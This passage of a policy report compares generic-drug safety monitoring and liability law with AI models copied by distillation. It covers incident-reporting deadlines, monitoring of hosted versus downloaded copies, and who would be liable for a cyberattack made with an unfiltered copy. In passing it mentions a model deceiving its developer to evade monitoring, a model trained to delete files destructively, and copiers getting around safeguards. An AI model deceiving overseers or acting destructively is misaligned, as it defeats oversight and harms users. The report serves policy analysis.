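The method therefore produces a manageable list of leads, but it doesn't measure risk. EMA, the EU's drug regulator, uses the same ratio and calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting".

Most harms go unreported, which is one reason for caution. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (2020) cites studies from the early 2000s that estimated that between 1% and 10% of adverse events reached the authorities, though reporting has increased substantially since then. At those rates, the 12 seizure reports could represent 120 to 1,200 seizures.

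FDA also can't tell from the reports how many people took the drug. Twelve seizures among 10,000 users would be alarming, but 12 among 10 million might be due to chance. In a disclaimer quoted by European Pharmaceutical Review, FDA warns that the "true incidence or prevalence of an event cannot be determined" from the reports alone.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the event. If another 300 patients reported nausea from the same drug, seizures would make up 2% of its reports instead of 4%. The ratio would fall from 10 to 5, although nobody's risk of a seizure had changed.

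### Which company's product was it?

A report is much less useful if it names the wrong product, which often happens with generics because patients and doctors tend to use the brand name. Chao, Skup and colleagues (2015), in *Nomenclature and Traceability Debate for Biosimilars*, measured this problem for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam and for enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots. They compared FDA's reports with a large database of insurance claims, which records the exact product each patient received.

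In the insurance data, brand and generic users had nearly the same rate of adverse events, as one would expect from equivalent drugs. In the FDA's data, the brand's rate rose steadily after generics arrived, reaching about 10 times the generics' rate for levetiracetam and 4 times for enoxaparin. Chao and colleagues concluded that people filing reports were blaming the brand for events in patients who had taken a generic. Thirty-eight generic versions of levetiracetam entered the market during the study, so few patients would have known which company's version they were taking.

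The researchers inferred this from the overall pattern, without checking individual patients' prescriptions. Brand companies may also collect complaints more diligently, which would explain some of the gap. Several of the researchers worked for AbbVie, which sells biological drugs and could benefit from the separate names for biosimilars that the paper recommends. Still, a tenfold difference absent from the insurance data is hard to explain without a lot of misattribution.

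The rule calls for companies to include the lot number and a product code in their reports. But Chao and colleagues found that the code was not mandatory in FDA's database, which required only an identifiable patient, a reporter, an event and a suspect drug. Researchers who want to separate generics from brands have had to infer the type from other details in the reports. For *An Algorithm to Identify Generic Drugs*, two reviewers checked each report for the manufacturer's name, the application number and the word "generic" or "brand". They classed a drug as definitely generic only if two of the three indicated a generic.

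Misattribution can create a false signal as well as weaken a true one. Suppose the drug in the seizure example is a generic, and the brand has 1,000 reports of its own, four of which mention seizures. If people wrongly name the brand in 200 of the generic's 300 reports, including eight of the 12 that mention seizures, the brand will have 12 seizure reports out of 1,200. Its ratio rises to about 2.5, which meets the criteria of Evans and colleagues. The generic's ratio stays close to 10, but it now depends on only four cases.

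People could easily blame the wrong AI model for harm. Someone harmed by a chatbot may know only the name of the app, or may assume that it runs on a famous model. If a copied model also writes in its source's style, people may blame the source.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

AI developers are starting to have reporting duties like those of drug companies. The table gives the deadlines in the European Commission's Code of Practice and in two state laws.

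| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
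| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report describes the harm, the victims and the events that led to it, as far as the developer knows them. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs the model received and any way someone got around its safeguards.

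The American definition is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and that New York's amended law adopts the same definition:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
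- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Copying a model through its answers doesn't meet the first definition, because the copier never touches the weights. If a criminal used a copy to break into one small company's network, the break-in probably wouldn't meet any of the four definitions, but it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code.

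New York's 72-hour deadline attracted attention because it is much shorter than California's normal one. *From Transparency to Oversight*, the law firm Kilpatrick's analysis of the Act before its amendments, suggests that companies may design their procedures around that deadline. But a short deadline achieves little if the developer never hears of the incident. All these rules also apply only to developers of certain very large or very capable models, so the maker of a cheaply trained copy may not have to report anything.

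*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) states that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, but this overlooks California's law. It also points out a gap in the European rules. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents, but the companies that build the model into their own products don't have to. Kilpatrick says these companies are often the first to notice when a model misbehaves.

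Unlike the drug rule, these duties do not depend on whether the harm was unexpected. AI models have no label listing known side effects. The nearest equivalent is the developer's published safety evaluation, and the maker of a copy may not have produced one. Without one, analysts would struggle to tell a new danger from one the developer should already have known about.

### Proposals modelled on drug safety

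Several recent proposals borrow from drug monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events from AI and cited the American systems for drugs and vaccines as examples. The report called such a system a critical first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford propose a system for reporting AI incidents, after comparing 11 existing reporting systems in medicine, transport and digital security. They would require AI developers to report a short list of severe events and let users and other companies report lesser ones voluntarily. They argue that starting with a broad list would overwhelm regulators with reports of little value. They also recommend using existing channels where possible, so that an AI failure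 in a medical device would be reported to the FDA.

Their plan gives the main duty to developers because they know most about how their models behave and fail. That is less true of a copier, which has never seen the source's internal test results. The copier may also fear that an incident report will draw attention to how it trained the model. Other industries have addressed similar fears by protecting people who report. Pilots who report safety problems to a system run by NASA get some protection from penalties such as licence suspension. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as the drug rule does. But neither was written for companies that might be hiding the origin of their product.

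Near misses are important because some of the harms that worry AI regulators, such as an engineered epidemic, are too severe to learn from by waiting for several cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) therefore counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. The EU's legal definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, though under the Code developers should also report patterns of near misses that may be connected to a serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

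Other researchers have focused on the lack of data on how many people use each system. *A pragmatic classification framework* warns that regulators can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one unless they estimate use and harm separately. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking each type of AI harm as epidemiologists track a disease, from the first rare cases through rapid growth until it becomes established. Regulators could then increase supervision when a harm enters a more serious phase. This would also require better usage data.

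A reporting form could also help show whether copies cause more harm than other models. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reports might show whether models without certain safeguards account for a disproportionate share of harm. For copies, the form would also need to record whether the developer trained the model on another company's outputs and, if so, which company's.

### Monitoring a hosted copy

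Whether the drug system can work for a copied model depends mainly on where the copy runs. The table covers each step for a hosted copy, which its maker runs on its own servers, and for a downloaded copy.

| Step | Hosted copy | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Users can report accidents, and the host can detect some misuse | Users can report accidents, but no host can detect misuse |
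| The developer tells the regulator | Possible, if the law requires it | The developer may never hear of the incident |
| Investigators identify the model | The host's logs can show the exact version | The user may have changed or renamed the model |
| Analysts estimate how common the harm is | The host can count users and requests | Nobody has a reliable count |
| The developer corrects the product | It can change the filters or close the service | It can't change or recall existing downloads |

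For hosted copies, the middle steps could work better than they do for drugs. A host can record which version of the model gave each answer and how many answers each version gave, so it wouldn't need the proportional reporting ratio. It could directly compare, for example, 12 incidents in 10 million conversations with one version and 3 in 10 million with the previous one. The host's logs would serve the same purpose as the insurance records that Chao and colleagues used.

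Users often can't tell which model answered them. Moonshot allegedly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, so a customer who complained about Kimi might have been complaining about an answer from Claude. Anthropic has also redirected some requests from Fable 5 to an older model. Regulators could find out which model had answered only from the logs, so they would need the power to inspect them.

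Detection is the weakest step, even for a hosted model. A patient who has a bad reaction knows that they took a drug and has reason to report it. When someone deliberately misuses an AI model, the user is the offender, and the victim may not know that a model was involved. The host has to find such cases itself, by scanning conversations or following up reports from the police and security companies.

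Accidents are closer to the medical case. If a model had the destructive habit that Dang and colleagues gave their student model and deleted a customer's files, the customer would probably notice and complain. Human reports remain important even where automatic monitoring is extensive. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

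Regulators could also borrow the five-day rule for drug distributors. A company that builds a copy into its own product would have to pass reports of serious harm to the copy's developer within five days and identify the exact version of the model it was using. The developer would then have to report the harm to the regulator. Under the EU Code, developers should already tell such companies how to report incidents, but this doesn't oblige the companies to report them.

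Keeping detailed logs puts users' privacy at risk, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has removed names or combined the records. A host could reduce this risk by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only those connected with a suspected incident.

With these measures, a hosted copy could have a monitoring system at least as good as the one for generic drugs. The main obstacle is that the maker of a small copy may have no legal duty to build one.

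### When the weights are on private machines

Monitoring works much less well once people can download a copy of the model, because the developer doesn't see what they ask or what the model answers. The EU deadlines then have little effect, since they start to run only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A criminal who runs a copy on their own computer won't tell the developer, and investigators may find nothing at the scene that identifies the model.

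The number of downloads is a poor estimate of the number of users. One company might download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a researcher might download it 50 times and never use it in public. Users can also train the model further, combine it with others or rename it. Someone reporting harm might then name a product the original developer has never heard of, and the harm might come from a change someone else made. Technical tests can sometimes help trace a model's origin.

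Some monitoring is still possible after release, because many people use open-weight models through a cloud company instead of running them on their own computers. The cloud company can keep logs, count users and block misuse much as the developer of a hosted copy can. A reporting duty on these companies would cover much ordinary use but miss the most dangerous users, who have the strongest reason to run the model privately.

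Public sources can fill part of the gap. Under the EU Code, developers should look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts reports from anyone. These sources are most useful for harms that victims recognise and journalists write about. They are unlikely to reveal that a copy helped someone plan a biological attack that never took place.

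Open weights do make reported problems quicker to investigate. When patients complained about Budeprion, the FDA needed volunteers, blood samples and several years to find out whether the tablet was faulty. An investigator with a plausible report about an open-weight copy can download the same file and try to reproduce the problem that day. Government institutes could also keep testing widely used copies after release, as new jailbreaks and other attack methods appear. These tests would show what a copy can do, but not how often people misuse it.

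Correction is the step in drug monitoring that can't be reproduced for open-weight AI models. When the FDA found that Budeprion didn't match the original drug, it could have the tablet withdrawn, and patients would run out. The developer of an open-weight copy can publish a safer version and ask cloud companies to remove the old one, but anyone who has the dangerous version can keep it indefinitely.

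This undermines part of the case for giving such copies a shorter evaluation. The FDA can approve a generic drug after a study of a few dozen volunteers partly because it expects to hear about problems and can act on them later. A regulator may be unable to do either for an open-weight copy, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

### Warning about the copies of a flawed source

A flaw found in a source model could be a useful warning about its copies. Drug regulators sometimes extend a warning about one drug to others in its class, because drugs that work in similar ways often have similar side effects. FDA set a more cautious precedent after the Budeprion tablet failed, by asking the makers of similar generics to test them instead of assuming that they were faulty too.

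Testing would be the right response for copied models too, because the distillation experiments show that copies inherit traits unpredictably. Whether a copy is likely to share a flaw depends largely on the kind of flaw. A fault in the source's filters is not evidence of a flaw in its copies. If the source turned out to have a dangerous ability that earlier tests had missed, its copies might well have it too. A bad tendency, such as deleting things too readily, might or might not have carried over. If several copies of one source showed the same odd behavior, the source's developer would also have reason to check the original.

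The EU Code comes close to recognising this connection. It defines a "similar model" as one that a developer assumes to have materially similar abilities and tendencies, which could include another company's copy. But its rules on serious incidents require a developer to report only on its own model. The first report must state any action the developer recommends to the authorities, so the developer of a source model could use it to recommend testing known copies.

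However, attackers could learn from a public warning which weakness to try. Computer security offers a better model here than drug labels. Gailmard and colleagues describe a pilot scheme, begun in 2022, in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA notified more than 7,600 organisations of weaknesses in their systems, leading to the repair of over 3 million vulnerabilities. An AI regulator could similarly alert the makers and hosts of copies privately and give them time to test and repair their models before it published the flaw. For an open-weight copy, the alert would reach the cloud companies hosting it but not the people running it on their own machines.

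## Who is liable when a generic drug causes injury

A safety report can lead to a new warning or a withdrawal, but it doesn't compensate people the drug has already injured. In the United States, those patients rely on state law, because federal drug law gives them no right to damages. The first version of the bill that became the 1938 drug law would have created that right, but witnesses told Congress that patients could already sue under state law. Patients' chances of compensation often depend on whether the pharmacist gave them the original drug or a generic.

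This difference comes from pre-emption, the constitutional rule that federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. One kind of conflict is impossibility, where a company can't obey both.

### The original maker's responsibility for its label

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, a drug for nausea, directly into her vein. The drug entered an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but gave no specific warning about this method of injection, although a drip almost entirely avoids the danger. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million in damages against Wyeth, the drug's maker.

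Wyeth argued that a state jury couldn't find the label inadequate after FDA had approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA's rules let the maker of an original drug strengthen a warning before getting the agency's approval. Wyeth had known of one such amputation since 1967, and Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 before hers. The company could therefore have improved the warning without breaking federal law. The Court wrote that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times".

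The Court left companies one defence, which is to show clear evidence that FDA would have refused the stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), it added that a judge rather than a jury should decide whether the defence applies, and that the company must show it had fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning.

### Why patients can't sue the generic's maker over its label

Doctors prescribed Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, to Gladys Mensing in 2001 and Julie Demahy in 2002. Their pharmacists supplied the generic, metoclopramide. After taking it for several years, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for that long. The label had mentioned it since 1985, but the FDA did not order its strongest form of warning until 2009.

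The women sued the generics' makers for failing to warn them adequately. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law barred the claims. If the women's allegations were true, state law required a stronger label, but federal law required the generic's label to match the original's at all times, so the companies couldn't comply with both.

The women's lawyers argued that the companies could have warned patients in other ways, either by using the quick procedure open to Wyeth or by writing to doctors. FDA told the Court that its rules allowed neither. The quick procedure lets a generic's maker copy a change to the original's label but not start one, and a letter containing a substantial new warning would conflict with the approved label.

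The companies could also have asked FDA to strengthen the original's label, which would have changed the generics' labels too. FDA believed they had a duty to ask. The majority replied that impossibility depends on what a company can do independently, and that state law required a safer label, not a request for one. If a conflict could be avoided because someone else might change their mind, there would be hardly any conflicts, since a company could always ask Congress to amend the law.

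The U.S. Supreme Court's four dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought companies that had never asked FDA for help couldn't claim that a better label was impossible. Their objection is fair, because asking FDA to fix a label is a much more ordinary step than asking Congress to rewrite a statute. Generic makers also have to monitor their own products, so they may learn of a danger before FDA does.

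The majority admitted that its ruling "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. If the pharmacists had given them Reglan, the women could have sued its maker under the Levine decision. By 2009, generics accounted for 75% of prescriptions dispensed in the United States.

### From warnings to design

Karen Bartlett's case ruled out another kind of claim. In December 2004 her doctor prescribed Clinoril for shoulder pain, and her pharmacist gave her generic sulindac made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare reaction that destroyed the skin on more than 60% of her body. She spent months in an induced coma and is now severely disfigured and nearly blind.

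The trial court dismissed Bartlett's claim about the warning because her doctor admitted he hadn't read the label. She went ahead with a claim that the drug's design was defective, meaning its dangers outweighed its benefits, and a jury awarded her more than $21 million.

In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award, again by five votes to four. Under New Hampshire law, a jury considers a product's usefulness, whether its maker could have reduced the danger, and whether the product carried an effective warning. Mutual couldn't legally change sulindac's active ingredient, and a drug with a single simple molecule can't be redesigned anyway. The majority reasoned that Mutual could therefore have avoided liability only by strengthening the warning, which it could not do under the *Mensing* decision.

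A lower court had suggested that Mutual could obey both laws by not selling sulindac. The majority rejected this because a company can avoid almost any conflict between laws by leaving the market, so accepting the argument would leave pre-emption with very little meaning.

Sotomayor (2013), dissenting in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Company, Inc. v. Karen L. Bartlett*, argued that New Hampshire had only required Mutual to compensate people injured by an unreasonably dangerous product, and had not ordered it to change anything. Liability might encourage a company to change its label, she argued, but an incentive is different from a legal command. The trial judge had told the jury to hold Mutual liable only if the drug, sulindac, was unreasonably dangerous despite its warning.

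Sotomayor's account fits the facts of the trial better. Bartlett lost her award because Mutual couldn't strengthen the drug's label, even though her doctor had never read it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision left open whether a state could make drug companies pay for injuries purely to spread the cost, without finding that they had breached any duty. It also left open claims that match a federal ban on selling drugs that are dangerous even when patients use them as directed. The parties appeared to agree that this ban applies only when significant new scientific evidence emerges that FDA has not seen.

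### Suing the original maker instead

Some patients have tried to sue the company that wrote the label, even though another company made the drug they took. Lawyers call this theory innovator liability. A California appeals court was the first to accept it, in *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), three years before *Mensing*. The court ruled that the maker of the original drug owes a duty of care to patients whose doctors foreseeably rely on its product information, even if the pharmacist supplies a generic.

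In *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), the California Supreme Court adopted the same rule for the whole state. The case concerned twins whose mother took generic terbutaline in 2007 to prevent premature labour. Terbutaline is an asthma drug, and the FDA had never approved it for this purpose, but by 2001 nearly half of its prescriptions were for delaying labour. The twins were later diagnosed with autism. They alleged that Novartis, which had sold the brand-name version, Brethine, knew or should have known of evidence that the drug could harm a fetus's brain. The court was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so it assumed the allegations were true.

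The court's main reason was that Novartis could foresee the harm. The maker of an original drug knows that every generic must copy its label, including any mistakes. The court compared the case with an earlier one in which a school district had written a misleading reference for a former employee, who then molested a student at his next school. The district owed a duty to the student, although it had no connection with her and she never saw the reference.

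The court also thought that the duty would require no extra work from a careful company, because federal law already requires it to keep the label up to date. When the company updates the label for its own customers, it also does so for the generic's users. Without the duty, the company has less incentive to update the label once generics arrive. FDA has estimated that pharmacists supply a generic about 94% of the time when one is available. If a bad label injured 100 patients in those proportions, only about six could sue the company that wrote the label without the duty in place.

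Novartis objected that it would become the insurer of its competitors' customers. The court replied that the claim concerned Novartis's own label, and that the maker of the original drug would not be liable for a generic company's manufacturing mistakes. Novartis also predicted that companies would fill labels with speculative warnings to protect themselves, but it offered no evidence that this had happened in California in the nine years since Conte.

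Novartis had sold the rights to Brethine almost six years before the twins' mother took terbutaline. The judges unanimously accepted innovator liability but split four to three on whether a company could still be liable after such a sale, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes "Innovator Liability"*. The majority allowed the claim because the new owner had kept using the same label, and the twins alleged that Novartis could have foreseen this. Alabama's high court had recognised innovator liability in 2014, though the state's legislature overrode it the following year, so the law firm is wrong to call California's the first state high court to do so.

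### Why most courts refuse

Agneshwar and Wiesner's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018) describes the California ruling as a significant departure from established law. According to LexBlog's *Massachusetts Stakes Out a Middle Ground and Allows Brand Drug Liability* (2018), nearly every other court that had considered innovator liability had rejected it, including all seven federal appeals courts that had considered it.

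The leading case against it is *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), which also concerned Phenergan. A six-week-old girl died after taking a generic version, promethazine, and her parents sued the maker of Phenergan for misrepresenting its safety. A federal appeals court held that this was really a product liability claim, which Maryland law allowed only against the company that made the product. The court also assumed that generic makers could strengthen their own labels and that patients could sue them if they failed to do so.

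Mensing later showed this assumption was wrong. The California Supreme Court noted that FDA did not recommend against giving promethazine to children under two until 2000, and added its strongest warning only in 2004. The court blamed the delay on the Foster ruling, but one drug's history can't show that a successful lawsuit would have brought the warning sooner.

The objection that the defendant didn't make or sell the product doesn't depend on Foster's mistake. West Virginia's highest court relied on it in *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), seven years after Mensing, in refusing to let a patient who took a generic antibiotic sue the maker of the original drug. Iowa's Supreme Court had also refused such claims in 2014. In *Deep Pocket Jurisprudence Swayed Massachusetts High Court in Pharma “Innovator Liability” Case* (2018), Schwartz, a critic at a law firm, objects to making a company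 pay for harm from a competitor's product.

The traditional rule holds a company liable only for injuries caused by its own product. This normally works because the company that makes a product also writes its warning, and customers have no reason to rely on the warning for a rival's product. But federal law requires a generic drug to carry the brand-name drug's warning. The rule therefore places responsibility on the generic manufacturer, which couldn't change the warning, and protects the brand-name manufacturer, which could.

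### The compromise in Massachusetts

Cost is a harder problem for innovator liability. Writing for the highest court in Massachusetts, Gants (2018) explained in *Rafferty v. Merck & Co., Inc* that a company can usually cover the injuries its product causes by charging slightly more for it. But claims over generics arise after the original has lost most of its sales, and they may continue for decades. Although the original's maker is best placed to prevent the harm, it would be paying for injuries from sales that earn it nothing. The generic makers collect the revenue from those sales and are better placed to pay, but they would pay none of the damages.

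The California court had concluded that the maker of the original drug was best placed to do both. It noted that the company gets years without competition in return for its duties, and often charges higher prices even afterwards. Neither court had good evidence about the effect on new drugs, and Gants acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much the extra liability would discourage research.

Brian Rafferty took generic finasteride for an enlarged prostate in 2010. The label warned of sexual side effects but indicated that they would end after he stopped taking it. He alleged that they continued and got worse, and that Merck had already added a warning about persistent problems to its labels in Sweden, Britain and Italy.

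The court decided that Rafferty couldn't sue Merck for ordinary negligence, but could sue if the company had recklessly disregarded an unreasonable risk of death or grave bodily injury. A company would be reckless if, for example, it learned that its drug was repeatedly killing people and deliberately left the danger off the label. The court sent the case back so he could try to meet this standard.

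The compromise limits the cost to original makers and deters the worst conduct. But a patient injured because of merely careless labeling still gets no compensation, and the court acknowledged that no other court had set the same limit.

### Liability and control over the warning

The table shows whom a patient injured by a generic can sue, judging mainly from these decisions.

| Complaint | Generic's maker | Original's maker |
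|---|---|---|
| The shared label left out a known danger | No | Yes in California; only for recklessness in Massachusetts; no in most other courts |
| The drug's design was too dangerous, under a test that considers its warning | No | The innovator-liability rulings cover only labels |
| The generic's maker produced a faulty batch | Yes | No |
| The generic's maker failed to copy an updated warning | Yes, in some courts | No |

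Liability for an inadequate warning has depended on who controlled the warning. Wyeth had to pay because it could have changed its label. Generic makers were not liable because federal law prevented them from changing theirs independently. They can still be liable for manufacturing defects and for failing to update their labels to match the brand-name drug's. Most state courts have also refused to hold brand-name makers, which control the warning, liable to people who took the generic, so patients injured because a generic's warning was inadequate may be unable to recover from either company.

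The liability gap affects safety as well as compensation. Generic makers have little financial reason to press for a better warning, and the original's maker has less reason than before generics arrived. The dissenters in the U.S. Supreme Court's Mensing decision cited studies suggesting that between a third and a half of generics no longer have an original on sale. A maker that has stopped selling the original must keep updating its label until the FDA formally withdraws the drug's approval, but it has few customers left who could sue.

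### Attempts to change the labelling rule

The Mensing majority noted that Congress and FDA were free to change the rules. In November 2013 FDA proposed to let generic makers strengthen their own warnings immediately, as the original drug's maker can. Patients could then have sued generic makers for failing to do so, because the makers would have been able to obey both state and federal law. The California court observed that such a rule might also justify reconsidering the original maker's duty.

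Generic companies objected that the change would raise their costs and could leave versions of the same drug with different warnings. FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

Congress made a smaller change in 2020, giving FDA a way to update the outdated labels of certain generics whose original drug had its approval withdrawn for reasons other than safety. But FDA still decides when to act, and generic makers still can't strengthen a warning on their own.

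## Who would be liable when a copied model causes harm

American drug law makes liability for a bad warning depend mainly on who controlled the warning. Copied AI models have no comparable rules, and no court appears to have decided a case about harm caused by a copied model, so judges would have to apply the general law of negligence and product liability.

Suppose a company trains a copy on a rival's outputs and publishes the weights for free. A second company hosts the copy without filters and sells access. A customer uses the copy to break into a hospital's network and shut it down. A stroke patient suffers lasting brain damage because her treatment starts late, and the hospital loses $10 million. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley argued at a hearing in September 2026 that if a recklessly made AI product crashes a hospital's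 emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. In its modern form, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

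B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without it and with it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that filters would cost the host $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is $4 million, so running the service without filters would be negligent. Real courts rarely have such numbers, and juries decide most cases on a general sense of what was reasonable.

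Product liability doesn't always require proof of carelessness, but the product must be defective. When the alleged defect is in the design, courts in many states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost.

Under either approach, the patient has a better chance of recovering damages than the hospital. Courts readily compensate physical injury, but many states don't let a business recover purely financial losses from a company it had no contract with. The hospital might have to base its claim on damage to its equipment or data, and judges disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage.

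### The copier

Generic drug makers avoided liability because federal law stopped them from changing their labels. A copier can't use that defence, because no law stops it from training its model to refuse harmful requests, reducing the model's hacking ability or keeping the weights private. The copier is closer to Wyeth, which had to pay because it could have improved its own warning.

A future safety law could accidentally give copiers the defence they lack. If a regulator accepted the source model's evaluation for a copy only when the two models' safeguards matched exactly, the copier could argue that it wasn't allowed to improve the copy's safeguards. The regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum standard for the safeguards instead.

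The copier's best defence is that the user committed the crime. But courts have long accepted that a defendant can be liable for harm from someone else's crime if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. They disagree about when a company owes strangers a duty to guard against criminals. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court ruled that gun makers owed no such duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were so far removed from the shooters. Yet in 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims of the September 11 attacks to sue Boeing over the design of its cockpit doors. The judge considered a takeover of the cockpit by hijackers a danger that Boeing should have foreseen.

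The copier would compare itself to the gun maker, because it never met the attacker and its model did what the user asked. The patient would reply that a model's safeguards, like a cockpit door, exist to stop misuse. Her argument seems stronger if the copier knew how well its model could hack. A developer that advertises a high score on a hacking benchmark, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3, would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

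A copier that never tested its model couldn't safely plead ignorance either. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, so releasing a powerful model without a dangerous-capability evaluation could itself be careless. Industry custom is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the question, so the copier could still be negligent even if most developers of open-weight models do little testing. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboat companies supplied them.

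A claim for a defective product also raises the question of whether a model is a product, since American product liability law developed around physical goods. The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. But it is a weak precedent for the hospital case because the judge was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, no third party had committed a crime, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

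### Would safeguards have prevented the attack?

Even if the copier was careless, the patient would have to show that proper safeguards would probably have prevented her injury. In numbers, that means

b × (1 − s) > 0.5,

where b is the chance that the safeguards would have blocked the user, and s is the chance that a blocked user would have carried out the attack some other way. If safeguards stop 98% of such attempts, the patient succeeds as long as s is below 49%. If they stop 60%, s must be below 17%. If they stop only 40%, she can't succeed.

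The copier would argue that s is high because other capable open-weight models were available, which is the marginal-risk argument used as a legal defence. Judges might refuse to consider it, because the law doesn't usually excuse a wrongdoer just because someone else was ready to do the same harm. A poisoner is responsible for a death even if a gunman was waiting outside to shoot the same victim. It is unclear how a court would apply this principle to interchangeable software.

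The value of b depends on which safeguard the patient says was missing. Trained refusals may not have helped her much, since GLM-5.2 never refused hacking tasks that stated no malicious purpose. She would do better to argue that the copier should have reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's example suggests this is a practical alternative design. But she would still need evidence that a weakened model would have failed against that hospital, and expert testimony on this could be expensive.

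### The source's developer

The developer of the source model neither made nor sold the copy, so an ordinary product liability claim against it would fail. Anyone harmed by the copy would need a legal theory like innovator liability, which in California lets people injured by a generic drug sue the company that wrote its label.

The main reason for innovator liability doesn't apply to copied models. When the maker of an original drug updates its label, it automatically protects the generic's users too. The developer of a source model can't protect a copy's users this way. Improving its own filters doesn't change the copy, and nothing the developer does obliges the copier or the host to add filters.

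Doctors also rely on the original label, whereas nobody in the hospital case relied on a statement by the source model's developer. When a rival copies a model, the original developer has made no assurances about the copy.

The patient's best argument against the developer of the source model is that it failed to prevent the copying. Anthropic has reported copying on a very large scale and warned that the copies lack safeguards, so the danger is foreseeable. It has also reported early signs that new safeguards sharply reduce the data distillers can collect. If effective protection was available at a reasonable cost, a developer that didn't use it might have been careless.

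Cases about stolen cars give this argument some support. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court held a truck's owner responsible after his driver left it unlocked with the key in the ignition, violating a city ordinance, and a thief ran someone over. But in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court decided that a driver who left her key in the car did not ordinarily owe a duty to people a thief might injure.

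The source developer has a stronger argument against liability than the owner of a stolen car. A car is already dangerous when the thief takes it, while a copier builds its own model and chooses that model's safeguards. The copy's hacking ability may also come largely from its own pre-training or from another source, so better protection of one model might not have prevented the attack. Zhipu, for example, allegedly turned to other models when Fable's safeguards blocked it. Liability could also discourage developers from publishing what they know about copying, because each report would become evidence that they foresaw the harm.

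These replies are persuasive when the developer made a reasonable effort to stop the copying. They are weaker if the developer knew that someone was extracting dangerous skills and could easily have closed the accounts, but kept them open for the revenue. The Massachusetts rule for drugs, which requires recklessness, would fit that situation. No court has yet adopted that rule or California's for AI.

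Licensing could change who is liable. An owner that lets others distil its model can make safeguards a condition of the licence, which gives it some of the control it would lack if the model were copied without its consent. In *Garcia*, the mother also sued Google, alleging that it supplied technology and helped build it into the chatbot, and the judge let her pursue Google as the maker of a component. A company that helps a partner distil its model and approves the result could face a similar claim, but a company whose outputs were secretly used by a rival had no part in designing the copy.

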